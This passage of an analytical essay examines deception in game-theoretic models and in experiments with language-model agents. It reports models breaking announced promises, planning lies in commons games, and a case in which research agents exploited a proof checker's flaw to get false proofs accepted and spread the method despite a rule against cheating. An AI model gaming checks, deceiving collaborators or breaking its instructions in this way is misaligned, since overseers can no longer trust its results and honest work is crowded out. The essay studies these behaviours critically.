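This cycle exists only if θ, the payoff lost by deceiving, lies between γ and β, here 0.25 and 0.5. If θ is below 0.25, deceivers beat both investigators and truth-tellers. If it is above 0.5, truth-tellers beat deceivers. Investigators would beat deceivers too, but they lose 0.25 to every truth-teller they meet, so truth-telling wins. Song and colleagues ran the game with θ at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, one value in each range, and found rotating flows among the strategies at 0.4.

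Lying must therefore reduce a deceiver's payoff by more than checking reduces an investigator's for investigators to restrain deceivers at all. That is a demanding condition. AI-written code shows the opposite pattern, since it often takes longer to review than to generate. Sarkadi notes that even for people, lying takes no more mental effort than telling the truth according to Information Manipulation Theory 2, whereas that effort is a central obstacle for liars in interpersonal deception theory, on which the 2021 model draws. If the first theory is right and nothing else reduces a liar's payoff, θ would be close to zero and deceivers would win the game outright.

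The results also depend on what agents care about. Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with another strategy cannot displace it, only when agents want to do better than others, and not when they care solely about their own payoffs. The payoffs above are for agents who want to do better than others. That seems a fair description of people competing for rank or market share, but less so of someone who corrects an encyclopedia because the error bothers them.

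Song and colleagues conclude from this and related work that it is probably impossible to deter deceivers who are willing to harm themselves to harm others. In their own game, however, even competitive deceivers lose out once θ exceeds 0.5, because each lie then leaves them behind the agent they deceived.

### Committed agents on three networks

Song and colleagues placed 900 agents on three kinds of network. In the square lattice, each agent has four neighbours. In the scale-free network, agents have about four connections on average, but a few have many more. In the fully connected population, every agent interacts with all the others.

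An agent's score is the sum of its payoffs against all its neighbours. At each update, an agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The chance of copying is about 73% if the neighbour's score is 0.1 higher and about 92% if it is 0.25 higher. Agents also switch strategy at random with a probability of 0.00001. The researchers averaged each result over 20 runs of 100,000 rounds, using only the last 5,000 rounds of each run.

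They then made some randomly chosen agents committed agents, which keep one strategy whatever they earn. Other agents can still copy them. Only this commitment makes them "AI" in the model. They do not reason or remember any better than the other agents, so a person who never changed strategy would have the same effect. Committed truth-tellers represent systems that add accurate statements without challenging anyone, while committed investigators represent fact-checkers and auditors.

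Committed truth-tellers increased deception among the remaining agents, while committed investigators increased truth-telling. The table gives the largest size of each effect and the share of committed agents at which it occurred. For the scale-free network, it shows the peak at low numbers of committed agents.

| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Deception among the others | Committed investigators | Truth-telling among the others |
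|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | about 70.0% | 20% | about 80.0% |

On the scale-free network, 18 truth-tellers or nine investigators out of 900 agents were enough to produce the peak. As the number of committed agents grew, the effect weakened and then rose to a second, lower peak at about 29–30%. An agent with many connections can gain or lose far more than one with few, so the placement of committed agents may matter a great deal. The researchers placed them at random and left deliberate placement to future work.

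### Why truthful agents can backfire

Song and colleagues attribute the harm done by committed truth-tellers to deceivers exploiting them. These agents are plentiful, honest and never retaliate, so deceivers have a steady supply of victims.

Judging by the payoffs, adding truth-tellers also handicaps investigators, and by more than it helps deceivers. Each meeting with a truth-teller puts an investigator 0.25 behind and a deceiver 0.10 ahead.

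In the fully connected population, simple arithmetic shows when each strategy earns more than another:

- Deceivers earn more than investigators when truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population.
- Truth-tellers earn more than deceivers when investigators exceed 20%.
- Investigators earn more than truth-tellers when deceivers exceed 50%.

When the population is exactly 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators, all three earn the same. Otherwise the proportions keep changing, because each strategy's success allows another to overtake it.

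Committed agents can break this cycle. If committed truth-tellers make up 35% of the population, deceivers always earn more than investigators, so the investigators disappear. Without investigators, deceivers also earn more than truth-tellers, and every agent that is free to change ends up deceiving. If committed investigators make up 25% instead, truth-tellers always earn more than deceivers, so the deceivers disappear and every agent that is free to change ends up telling the truth.

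This reasoning predicts thresholds of 30% and 20%, the same values at which Song and colleagues found their peaks. It strictly applies only to the fully connected population, because agents in the other networks meet just a few neighbours, whose mix can differ from that of the whole population.

### Why more committed agents can appear to do less

Adding committed agents beyond the peak made the measured effect smaller. Song and colleagues attribute this to how committed agents change the cycle. On the square lattice, a small number shifts the average mix while all three strategies continue to cycle. At the peak, one strategy stays close to extinction for long periods. With still more committed agents, further strategies drop out and the population almost stops changing. The researchers also suggest that deceivers, once numerous, meet one another more often and gain nothing from it. They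 conclude that operators should calibrate the number of AI agents rather than simply maximise it.

The figures for the fully connected population suggest a simpler explanation. Above the thresholds, all agents free to change should adopt the same strategy, so the effect among them should reach 100% and stay there. But the reported peaks are 70.0% with 30% committed truth-tellers and 80.0% with 20% committed investigators, which are exactly the shares of the whole population that aren't committed agents.

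The paper describes its percentages as shares of the agents that are not committed, but the match suggests that they are shares of all 900. If so, the fully connected results decline after the peak only because committed agents make up more of the population. Extra investigators would be wasteful, since everyone else already tells the truth, but they would not make anyone less honest.

On the same reading, the lattice results would be stronger than they look. Deceivers would make up about 98% of the uncommitted agents at the first peak, and truth-tellers about 93% at the second. In the scale-free network, however, the effect falls and then rises again, while the number of places left for other agents only falls. Some of that dip must therefore come from a real change in behaviour, not just from replacing agents.

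Random switching keeps the cycle going but does not seem to create it. When Song and colleagues turned off random switching on the square lattice, the runs typically still cycled for a time before a single strategy took over.

### A penalty that reduces the deceiver's loss

Song and colleagues also tested what they call an exposure penalty, represented by ε. With this term included, a deceiver that meets an investigator receives

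γ − θ − ε(γ − θ) = (1 − ε)(γ − θ)

At θ = 0.4, γ − θ is −0.15, so subtracting ε times that amount raises the deceiver's payoff. A larger "penalty" therefore reduces the deceiver's loss from exposure, and it reduces the investigator's gain by the same amount. The table shows this for the values the researchers used. It also gives the mix at which all three strategies earn the same in a fully connected population.

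| ε | Deceiver's payoff against an investigator | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.150 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1 | −0.135 | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.4 | −0.090 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.8 | −0.030 | 66% | 8% | 26% |

In the simulations, too, populations spent more time near the mixes of deceivers and investigators, with few truth-tellers, as ε rose. This suggests that the simulations used the formula as printed and that the problem is more than a misprint.

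The term reduces a deceiver's payoff when θ is below γ. But deceivers already beat investigators in that range, and they still do for any ε below 1, so the term never removes their advantage.

The researchers conclude that exposure penalties alone neither end the cycle nor stabilise truth-telling. They are right about the cycle, even for a real penalty, because subtracting a further amount from exposed deceivers does not change which strategy beats which. The experiment does not support the view that penalties fail to help truth-tellers, because it did not impose a penalty in the relevant range. If exposure put a deceiver a further 0.25 behind, the mix at which all strategies earn the same would be about 33% deceivers, 53% truth-tellers and 13% investigators. Truth-tellers would be the largest group, and they would need fewer investigators to protect them.

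In the grid model of Szolnoki and Perc, deception did better when its cost rose. The 2026 result should not count as another case of this, because it did not come from a rise in cost.

### An arms race between deceivers and investigators

Investigators in the network study never make mistakes, but real ones face opponents who try to anticipate them. Anticipating an investigator depends on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. This reasoning can have several levels: a deceiver may consider what an investigator believes, the investigator may consider what the deceiver expects it to believe, and so on.

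*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), also by Sarkadi, put deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind into one evolving population. Investigators had to be one level above deceivers to dominate them. Each side's advantage therefore pushed the other towards a higher level, producing a repeating cycle of dominance.

A committed investigator with fixed abilities could therefore work well at first and then fall behind. Its operator would have to keep improving it, which adds to the cost of checking. Sarkadi points out that people cannot extend this reasoning indefinitely. Machines may be able to take it further, both to deceive and to detect deception.

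There are other ways to catch a deceiver besides adding levels of reasoning. Human interrogators sometimes pretend to know something so that a suspect's answer confirms it, and Sarkadi cites evidence that training in such methods improves detection. Song and colleagues cite recent work in which agents limited the damage from deceivers with greater reasoning ability, but say this is possible only when agents care about their own payoffs and not about outdoing others.

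### Who pays for verification

Truth-tellers in the Deceiver's Game benefit when investigators keep deceivers in check, but contribute nothing to the investigating. Although honest, they are free-riders, like the second-order free-riders who cooperate but leave punishment to others.

Committed investigators avoid this problem in the game because they keep investigating even at a loss. In the fully connected population, slightly more than 180 of them would be enough to make the remaining agents, just over 700, tell the truth. Each investigator would then keep checking all those honest agents at a loss, without catching any deceivers. The model does not specify who covers that loss. In practice, some AI agents have audited their peers while working on a shared library of proofs, but there too somebody had to pay for the computing.

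*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers people who use AI systems in their own work. A fluent, confident answer looks competent whether or not it is accurate, so users have to check it themselves. How hard this is depends on how well they know the subject and AI. Over time, users adjust their behavior based on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Those who mainly want to produce more may start accepting answers by default. They then discover mistakes late, which gives them little reason to change.

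Hila treats the choice between checking and unchecked delegation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does best by delegating while others check, and worst by checking while others delegate. Everyone would be better off if all checked than if nobody did, but each person has a reason to stop checking. The argument is conceptual, and Hila assumes this ranking of outcomes without data. The ranking is plausible when errors mostly harm other people, as when someone posts an unchecked answer on a public site, but less plausible for a programmer who will have to repair the faulty code.

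Even people who want to check may come under pressure to stop, a state that Hila calls delegation lock-in. The value of delegating to one user is

U = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved, and r is the gain from doing what others do. Quality falls beyond some level of use because undetected errors spread and people lose the skills to spot them.

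Suppose the value of work is its quality divided by the effort it takes. Careful work with a quality of 0.95 and an effort of 1 has a value of 0.95. Delegation takes half the effort, and widespread use lowers its quality from 0.9 to 0.6. Its value then falls from 1.8 to 1.2, but this is still higher than the value of careful work, even before adding the gain from doing what others do. Dividing quality by effort is questionable where a single error can be serious, such as a wrong dose in a medical article, because the time saved does not make up for the error.

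Hila does not think lock-in is inevitable. A persistent minority who value accuracy or understanding could prevent it, especially where people openly discuss how they use AI and hold one another to their agreements. Institutions could also change the incentives through audits, penalties, and rules on disclosing AI use and recording sources. Enforcing those rules would shift some of the burden from individual readers to the institutions.

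AI developers could reduce the work of checking answers by including evidence that is easy to verify. Hila warns that they may gain more from making answers look trustworthy. The Deceiver's Game gives some idea of what easier checking could achieve. In a fully connected population, within the range where the strategies cycle, the share of deceivers at which all three strategies earn the same is γ/β, where γ is the amount a check subtracts from an investigator's payoff. Subtracting more from deceivers' payoffs leaves that share at 50% and only replaces investigators with truth-tellers, whereas reducing γ from 0.25 to 0.1 lowers it to 20%.

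## Language models that lie about a shared resource

The simulated agents described so far could only follow strategies that researchers had written for them, but a language model can read the rules of a game, talk to the other players and work out its own strategy. Since 2024, researchers have used language models as players in games about shared resources, and some have recorded how often the models act differently from what they announced. The models often do, but how much they lie poorly predicts how much of the resource they use up.

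### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2024 paper by Giorgio Piatti and others, introduced GovSim, a test used as a basis for many later studies. In its fishing version, agents simultaneously choose how much to catch, then discuss the results. The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock collapses, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Two other versions involve a pasture and pollution. Few models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Larger proprietary models did better, as *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes.

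*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a simplified version of GovSim. The pool holds up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round. If five agents take 10 each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they do this for 11 rounds and empty the pool in the twelfth, they collect 650 units in total. If each takes 20 in the first round, the game ends with a total of 100. This version leaves out GovSim's discussion and its hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as the agent is about to take.

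*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write their own rules for the fishery, much as Ostrom's fishers did. They can fine members for excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel someone. When fish were abundant, all five agents survived 22.5 percentage points more often with self-government than without it. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the advantage disappeared. The agents voted down their own proposals for laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members.

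### A game with a false rule

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies deception with a more hostile game than GovSim, which was not designed for that purpose. Agents in this game can also attack one another. Twenty agents share a stock of brown blocks, which represents the biosphere. Each starts with 5 black blocks (polluting industry), 10 green blocks (clean industry) and 5 red blocks (military force), and can build more. Black blocks use up the brown stock every round, and so do any red blocks an agent holds in excess of its green ones. If the stock runs out, everyone loses. If it lasts 40 rounds, the survivors win together, unless one agent has eliminated all the others.

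An agent can attack one neighbour per round, and has about five neighbours on average. To win, it needs more red blocks than the defender. Both then lose as many red blocks as the defender had, and the attacker can seize one block of industry for each red block it has left. An agent without industry is out of the game.

At the start, the 20 agents together use 100 brown blocks per round, or 4,000 over a full game if nothing changes. Bhandary and colleagues tried starting stocks from 1,000 to 10,000. They also told the agents, falsely, that clean industry could regenerate the stock, a deception they call gaslighting. Since every run included this false claim, and no comparison group knew the truth, the experiment cannot show how much the claim affected the agents.

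All the agents ran on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. In some runs they declared whether and whom they would attack in the next round, and the researchers compared each declaration with what the agent then did. They counted three kinds of lie:

- In a bluff, the agent announces an attack and makes none.
- In a diversion, it announces one target and attacks another.
- In a backstab, it promises peace and attacks.

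This method does not require interpreting the model's reasoning, but it counts a change of plan as a lie. An agent might announce an attack on a neighbour and then attack someone else because a rival eliminated that neighbour first. With more than 300 attacks in a typical run, such changes are probably fairly common.

The agents broke 44% of their declarations when the researchers did not mention lying, and 65% when they expressly allowed it. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34%. At least some of these diversions were probably deliberate, because permission to lie hardly changes how often targets disappear. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2% of declarations.

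The table shows how much of the brown stock remained at the end of the game in each comparison. The lying rates for permission combine runs with and without memory of reputations.

| What the agents were given | Stock left without it | Stock left with it | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of their neighbours' blocks | 3.5% | 22.6% | Not reported |
| Declarations | 26.2% | 42.3% | Possible only with declarations |
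| Permission to lie | 40% | 46% | Rose from 44% to 65% |
| Memory of neighbours' past honesty | 40% | 54% | Similar overall, fewer backstabs |
| Permission and memory together | 40% | 61% | Not reported separately |
| The current size of the stock | 73% | 57% | 65–70% either way |

The first row covers 96 runs, one for each combination of settings. The next four rows cover only runs with starting stocks of 6,000 or more, because most populations that started with less had died out. The last row compares five runs with five others, all with a starting stock of 10,000.

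These figures are rough. The four combinations of permission and memory average about 50%, yet the paper gives 42.3% for all runs with declarations. Unequal numbers of runs across the combinations could explain part of the gap, but the extinction rates (13% without memory, none with it and 7% overall) suggest that nearly half the runs had memory, which should put the overall figure at 46% or more.

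A larger remaining stock does not necessarily mean that agents showed restraint. Declarations cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40% to 7%, but the average share of agents surviving fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly from 303 to 334 per run. Battles destroy red blocks, and eliminated agents build nothing more, so fighting may have preserved some of the biosphere. This explanation does not account for the effect of permission to lie, which raised the survival rate as well, from 26% to 40% in runs without memory.

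In Bhandary and colleagues' results for the rich starting level, agents who were told the current stock left less of it, although the researchers state in their abstract that this information reduced depletion. They suggest that these agents used the stock less cautiously because they knew it was safe. With a starting stock of 2,000, the same information reduced attacks from 284 to 223, but every run still ended in extinction.

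Depletion did not rise and fall with lying in this game. Permission to lie increased lying but reduced depletion, memory reduced depletion without reducing lying overall, and information about the stock increased depletion without changing the rate of lying. In the evolutionary models of deception, lies ruined cooperation because they protected free-riders from punishment. In this game, the agents lied about whom they would attack, which has no direct effect on the biosphere.

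Bhandary and colleagues also ran the game with simple rule-based agents. Seven fixed numbers determined what each agent built and three determined how it attacked, and all agents in a run had the same numbers. The researchers drew these numbers at random and selected the 1% of runs whose resource levels and attack rates were closest to those of the language models. These runs clustered around particular levels of aggression, risk aversion and opportunism. They reproduced the overall trends but not the differences between prompts. Since rule-based agents make no declarations, lying isn't needed to explain the general pattern of depletion.

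### Promises that models ignore

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested promise-breaking more directly. They had nine models play six one-shot games, each with three to five players. A single model played in each test. The researchers told it what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They used the most common of five answers as that choice. On average, the models broke 56.6% of these assigned promises.

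In one of the games, a fishing commons, each of N fishermen catches between 0 and 5 fish. If they catch more than 3N in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Otherwise they keep what they caught. The table gives each model's overall rate of broken promises, followed by its results in the five-player fishing game.

| Model | Broken, all games | Broken, fishing | Model gained, group no worse off | Model saved the lake without gaining | Neither gained |
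|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 76% | 49% | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 56% | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 78% | 56% | 6% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 74% | 33% | 6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 57% | 23% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 56% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 82% | 55% | 6% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 74% | 15% | 6% | 53% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 38% | 6% | 6% | 27% |

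Many broken promises in the fishing game did no harm by the researchers' measure, which assumes that everyone else caught what they had announced. If five fishermen each announce 2 fish, one of them can take 5 without bringing the total above 15. A model could also gain by catching fewer fish than it had announced, if that saved the lake. Shi and colleagues call the last column "sabotaging", but it includes choices that made no difference because the other catches were already enough to ruin the lake.

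A model also could not profit from ruining this lake, since a collapse leaves it with nothing, whereas Hardin's herdsman profits while the pasture declines. The public goods game in the same study is a better test of exploitation. In that game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of their promises, always by contributing less than they had announced, while Qwen3-30B broke none.

The 83% rate arises because each model received every possible announcement from 0 to 5 equally often, so a player that always contributes nothing breaks five promises out of six. More generally, a player whose choice never depends on its own announcement breaks 83% of promises in games with six options and 50% in games with two. Three of the games have six options and three have two, so such a player would break 66.7% on average, which is GPT-5-mini's overall rate.

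GPT-5-mini, the model behind every agent in the sustainability game, therefore seems to have ignored its announcements. Other evidence suggests that this was common. A second model, GPT-5.1, rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most of the reasoning showed little or no recognition that the player had promised something else. Shi and colleagues describe this more as unreflective pursuit of the payoff than as deliberate deceit. They caution that written reasoning may not capture everything that influenced the choice.

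### Lies planned in advance

The models made their own promises in a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, they wrote private plans, made public announcements in turn, and then chose their actions. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted each of the other players. A broken promise counts as planned if the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement and the agent then followed that plan.

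The researchers repeated each condition 20 times. The table shows the results of the fishing game in groups where all five agents used the same model. If a group shares the lake equally without collapsing it, each agent can catch up to 3 fish.

| Model | Promises broken | Planned | Impulsive | First to last round | Average catch kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 40% | 34% | 86% to 71% | 1.12 |
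| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 48% | 6% | 95% to 41% | 1.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 3% | 7% | 31% to 7% | 2.05 |

The two models that broke the most promises did worst. All the Claude groups collapsed the lake in the first round, and their average catch then rose to between 1.06 and 1.86. Llama agents mostly kept their promises and caught about 2 fish each, well below the limit. The lake recovers for the next round even after a collapse, so agents face the same temptation each round without causing lasting depletion.

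Other models could exploit Llama's restraint. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, it averaged 3.58 fish, compared with 2.08 for the Llama agents. A GPT-5.2 agent that announced last averaged 3.83, compared with 1.98 for the Llama agents. The total catch stayed below the level at which the lake collapses, so the group could support these free-riders indefinitely.

The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. Llama broke 98% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and gain by ordering an expensive dish. But it usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so the lie harmed nobody. The five Llama agents earned about 3 each, while GPT-5.2 agents, which broke nearly as many promises by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, earned 2. A count of lies is therefore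 weak evidence of exploitation unless it also records who gained from them.

### Idle servers and accurate information

Agents can also waste a shared resource without lying or taking too much. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents a job to run on one of two simulated servers. Server A failed, then recovered with room for six jobs per round, while server B always had room for two. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after it had recovered.

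Agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, the researchers had sent all the earlier jobs to B. Without an explanation that A might recover, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word explanation, the share of agents that tried A ranged from about 1% to 58% for Luna and from about 1% to 99% for Haiku, depending on the layout of the status report.

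The main test began with nine jobs left and one round to go. Ezaki and colleagues showed the agents a true record that server A had just completed a job. Servers A and B could together have completed eight more. Without coordinating, the agents could have averaged 7.4 if each had chosen A with a probability of 74%. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every job to A, which left B almost idle, and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 on average.

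This was not restraint, and it did not benefit the individual agents either. When eight others choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents remained did not solve the problem, because the agents had the same information and tended to respond to it in the same way.

Sol and Gemini completed more jobs when each of the nine agents in a group received a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it. They completed an average of 7.25 jobs, compared with 5.12 for Sol and 5.50 for Gemini when all nine agents received the same number. Haiku kept choosing A in both cases, and spread its jobs only when the researchers gave it an explicit rule.

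The loss depends on demand. Sending every job to A wasted nothing if only six jobs remained or if the agents had another round. This game is the closest of these to the facilities behind a knowledge commons. For example, agents that all read the same notice about a working server could overload it while a second copy of the site sits unused.

### Conditions that change how much agents take

The experiments suggest that exploitation depends on several conditions, though some rest on only a few runs:

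- Agents take more when the payoffs reward it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke about half its promises in the fishing game but none in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, so that shirking gains nothing.
- They take more when others hold back, as the mixed groups with Llama showed.
- News that a resource is plentiful may make them less careful. The evidence for this is five runs of one small model in each condition.
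- Sight of what neighbours hold, announcements of plans and records of past honesty all left more of the biosphere, although fighting may account for part of the benefit.
- Rules that agents write for themselves help while there is enough for everyone.
- Experience of the results reduces promise-breaking in some models and games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost for the group, GPT-5.2 instead broke more promises over time.

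Group size made little difference to promise-breaking in the one-shot games, even when Shi and colleagues tested up to ten players in three of them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which better reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Similarly, Ezaki and colleagues found that Sol and Opus crowded onto one server even with extended reasoning.

These games are more informative about exploitation than about pollution. The agents use up fish, brown blocks or server capacity rather than a body of knowledge, and their false statements pollute only the information about how players will use or fight over the resource. A false declaration also stops mattering after a round, whereas a false encyclopedia entry can mislead readers until someone removes it.

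### Do the prompts produce the behaviour?

Only the sustainability game directly tests what happens when a prompt mentions lying. Permission to lie raised the rate of lying from 44% to 65%, so it accounts for about a third of the lies in the runs that had it. Bhandary and colleagues do not print their full prompts, so it is hard to rule out that other cues contributed to the rest.

Shi and colleagues did not tell the models in either study that they could lie. But the prompts described a "strategic game" and gave each agent the goal of maximising its own payout. In the repeated games, they also asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say in public, which may suggest that the two can differ. They later reminded the agent that its final choice was private. Neither study included a comparison in which they told agents to keep their word, or one in which they left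 out the instruction to maximise.

The prompts cannot be the only cause, because Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in one game and broke 62% in another under the same instructions. The models were also responding to the payoffs. A sceptic could still reply that they were simply playing well. Bluffing about an attack is ordinary play in a war game, and a poker player who bluffs is not therefore likely to falsify accounts. Bhandary and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may have avoided backstabbing because they had learned from their training data to expect retaliation in such games.

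None of these studies compared a game with the same choice presented as real work. *Theory of Scene* varies the story, describing the same arithmetic as a lake, a pasture and a river shared by factories, but all three are still fictional. A better test would keep the payoffs and describe the task as, say, maintaining a shared reference file, with announcements presented as progress reports. If models then broke far fewer promises, the game setting would probably explain much of the promise-breaking in these studies.

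Until someone runs such a test, the percentages should not be read as estimates of how often agents lie elsewhere, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading those from the repeated games that way. The results do support the narrower warning that an operator who tells agents to maximise their own results should not rely on their unenforced promises, even if the agents show no sign of plotting. Evidence about conduct outside games has to come from real tasks, such as the work of research agents on a shared library of proofs, where some dishonesty arose without a game to prompt it.

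## One hundred research agents and a shared library of proofs

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a group of AI agents that filled a shared library with false proofs. The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would work together on mathematics. Their instructions presented the work as a scientific conference and forbade cheating. Some agents cheated anyway, and others protested without being asked to.

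### The 27 minutes

The paper reports that all 100 agents ran on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona. They worked on 71 problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The problems ranged from easy exercises to unproved conjectures. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic checker accepted a proof, the system copied the file into the library for everyone to study.

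Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the run started at 11:18 UTC and that the agents had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15. One agent, called prover-theta, then discovered that the checker did not fully verify that a submission proved the required statement. Over the next 27 minutes, the checker accepted agents' false proofs for the remaining 34 problems. The first 37, which presumably included most of the easy ones, had taken 57 minutes.

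Much of the cheating spread through the library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Agents that browsed it for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed, and wrote the method into their own reference files. Some also shared it in private messages.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
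| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it, and audited proofs, warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs until the problems ran out |

The 14% cheating rate is misleadingly low because most agents never noticed what was going on, so they never had to choose whether to cheat. Of the 38 agents that did notice, 14 cheated, or 37%. The 24% figure combines auditing, warning, boycotting and complaining, and some agents did several of these.

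### What the false proofs damaged

The library was meant to help agents learn from one another's proofs, but it also made cheating easy to copy. An agent could use a false proof as a worked example and adapt it to the next problem. The system published every accepted file, so the agent that wrote a false proof did not have to advertise it, and the checker's approval made the proof look trustworthy.

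Checking took more effort. An auditor had to read a file that the checker had already approved, suspect it, and work out what it really proved. Prover-rho, one of the whistleblowers, built its own test to confirm the flaw. Auditors got no credit for this work, and the supply of open problems shrank while they did it. Evolutionary models would predict few investigators under these conditions, yet nearly a quarter of the agents did some policing. Unlike the simulated agents in those models, they did not simply copy whoever earned most. Their training presumably disposed some of them to object to fraud even when objecting gained them nothing.

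The cheating agents' false proofs polluted the library and also used up the open problems. These problems were a common-pool resource because each one locked permanently once the checker accepted a submission. Unlike a false encyclopedia article, which can be corrected, a false proof stopped everyone else from submitting a true one.

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that only the organisers, not the agents, could remove a false proof, block an agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty.

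The cheating DeepMind agents were less clearly deceivers in the sense used so far. A checker has no beliefs, so fooling it is deception only if the agents meant to mislead the people who would read the results. The false proofs did mislead other agents, and one whistleblower told its peers that they had "been swindled". But the cheating agents got their credit from the checker, and would have got it even if every other agent had known the proofs were false. Some of them openly shared the method. They seem to have added false proofs to the library without caring whether they misled anyone. The deceivers in the 2021 simulation, by contrast, escaped fines only as long as others mistook them for contributors.

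### Why the complaints changed nothing

Prover-beta found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem to one of them. It warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped working until the organisers restored the integrity of the system. Prover-rho posted a warning on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheating agents and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some converts, proposed repairs to the checker.

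The complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers didn't read until after the run, when all the problems had been claimed. Even an organiser watching the channel would have had less than half an hour to act. The boycotts put no pressure on the cheating agents either, because each agent that stopped work left them more problems to claim.

Warnings between agents could have slowed the spread without help from the organisers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives a likely reason why they did not. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it and only forbidden code could pass. Agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

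In one experiment, the record contained a teammate's cheat, and an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. Among agents who saw the warning, 20% cheated when the record left out whether the cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. The checker had approved every false proof in the DeepMind library, so the whistleblowers there were also warning against cheats that had visibly worked, which is harder.

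Where a warning appears also matters. In another of Vaid's experiments, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when the record itself included a note from an honest agent, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. In a team whose record left the cheat unlabelled, a second chat warning cut the number of cheating agents from 12 in 80 to 2 in 80. The DeepMind whistleblowers used private messages, the public board and bug reports, so many agents may have received only one warning or none.

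### Does seeing a cheat make agents cheat?

The detailed timeline and percentages from the DeepMind study describe one run. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same split appeared in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. However, the repeated runs do not show why the cheating spread. It may have spread because agents saw others succeed, because locking problems put patient agents at a disadvantage, or because several agents would have found the flaw on their own.

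The converts' notes point to the first two. One agent saw that false proofs went unpunished and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Another wrote "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" as the pool of problems shrank. The notes are useful but not conclusive evidence. It would be more informative to do one run without the library and another in which problems stayed open after the first solution.

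Prover-phi also guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test for exploitation. If other agents suspected this, some may have blown the whistle because they thought they were being watched. The run shows that an instruction not to cheat was not enough to prevent cheating among these agents, and that some will object without being told to. It does not show how common either behaviour is among other models.

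Vaid provides some of the missing comparisons in 17 preregistered experiments. One varied the number of accepted cheats in the team record. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

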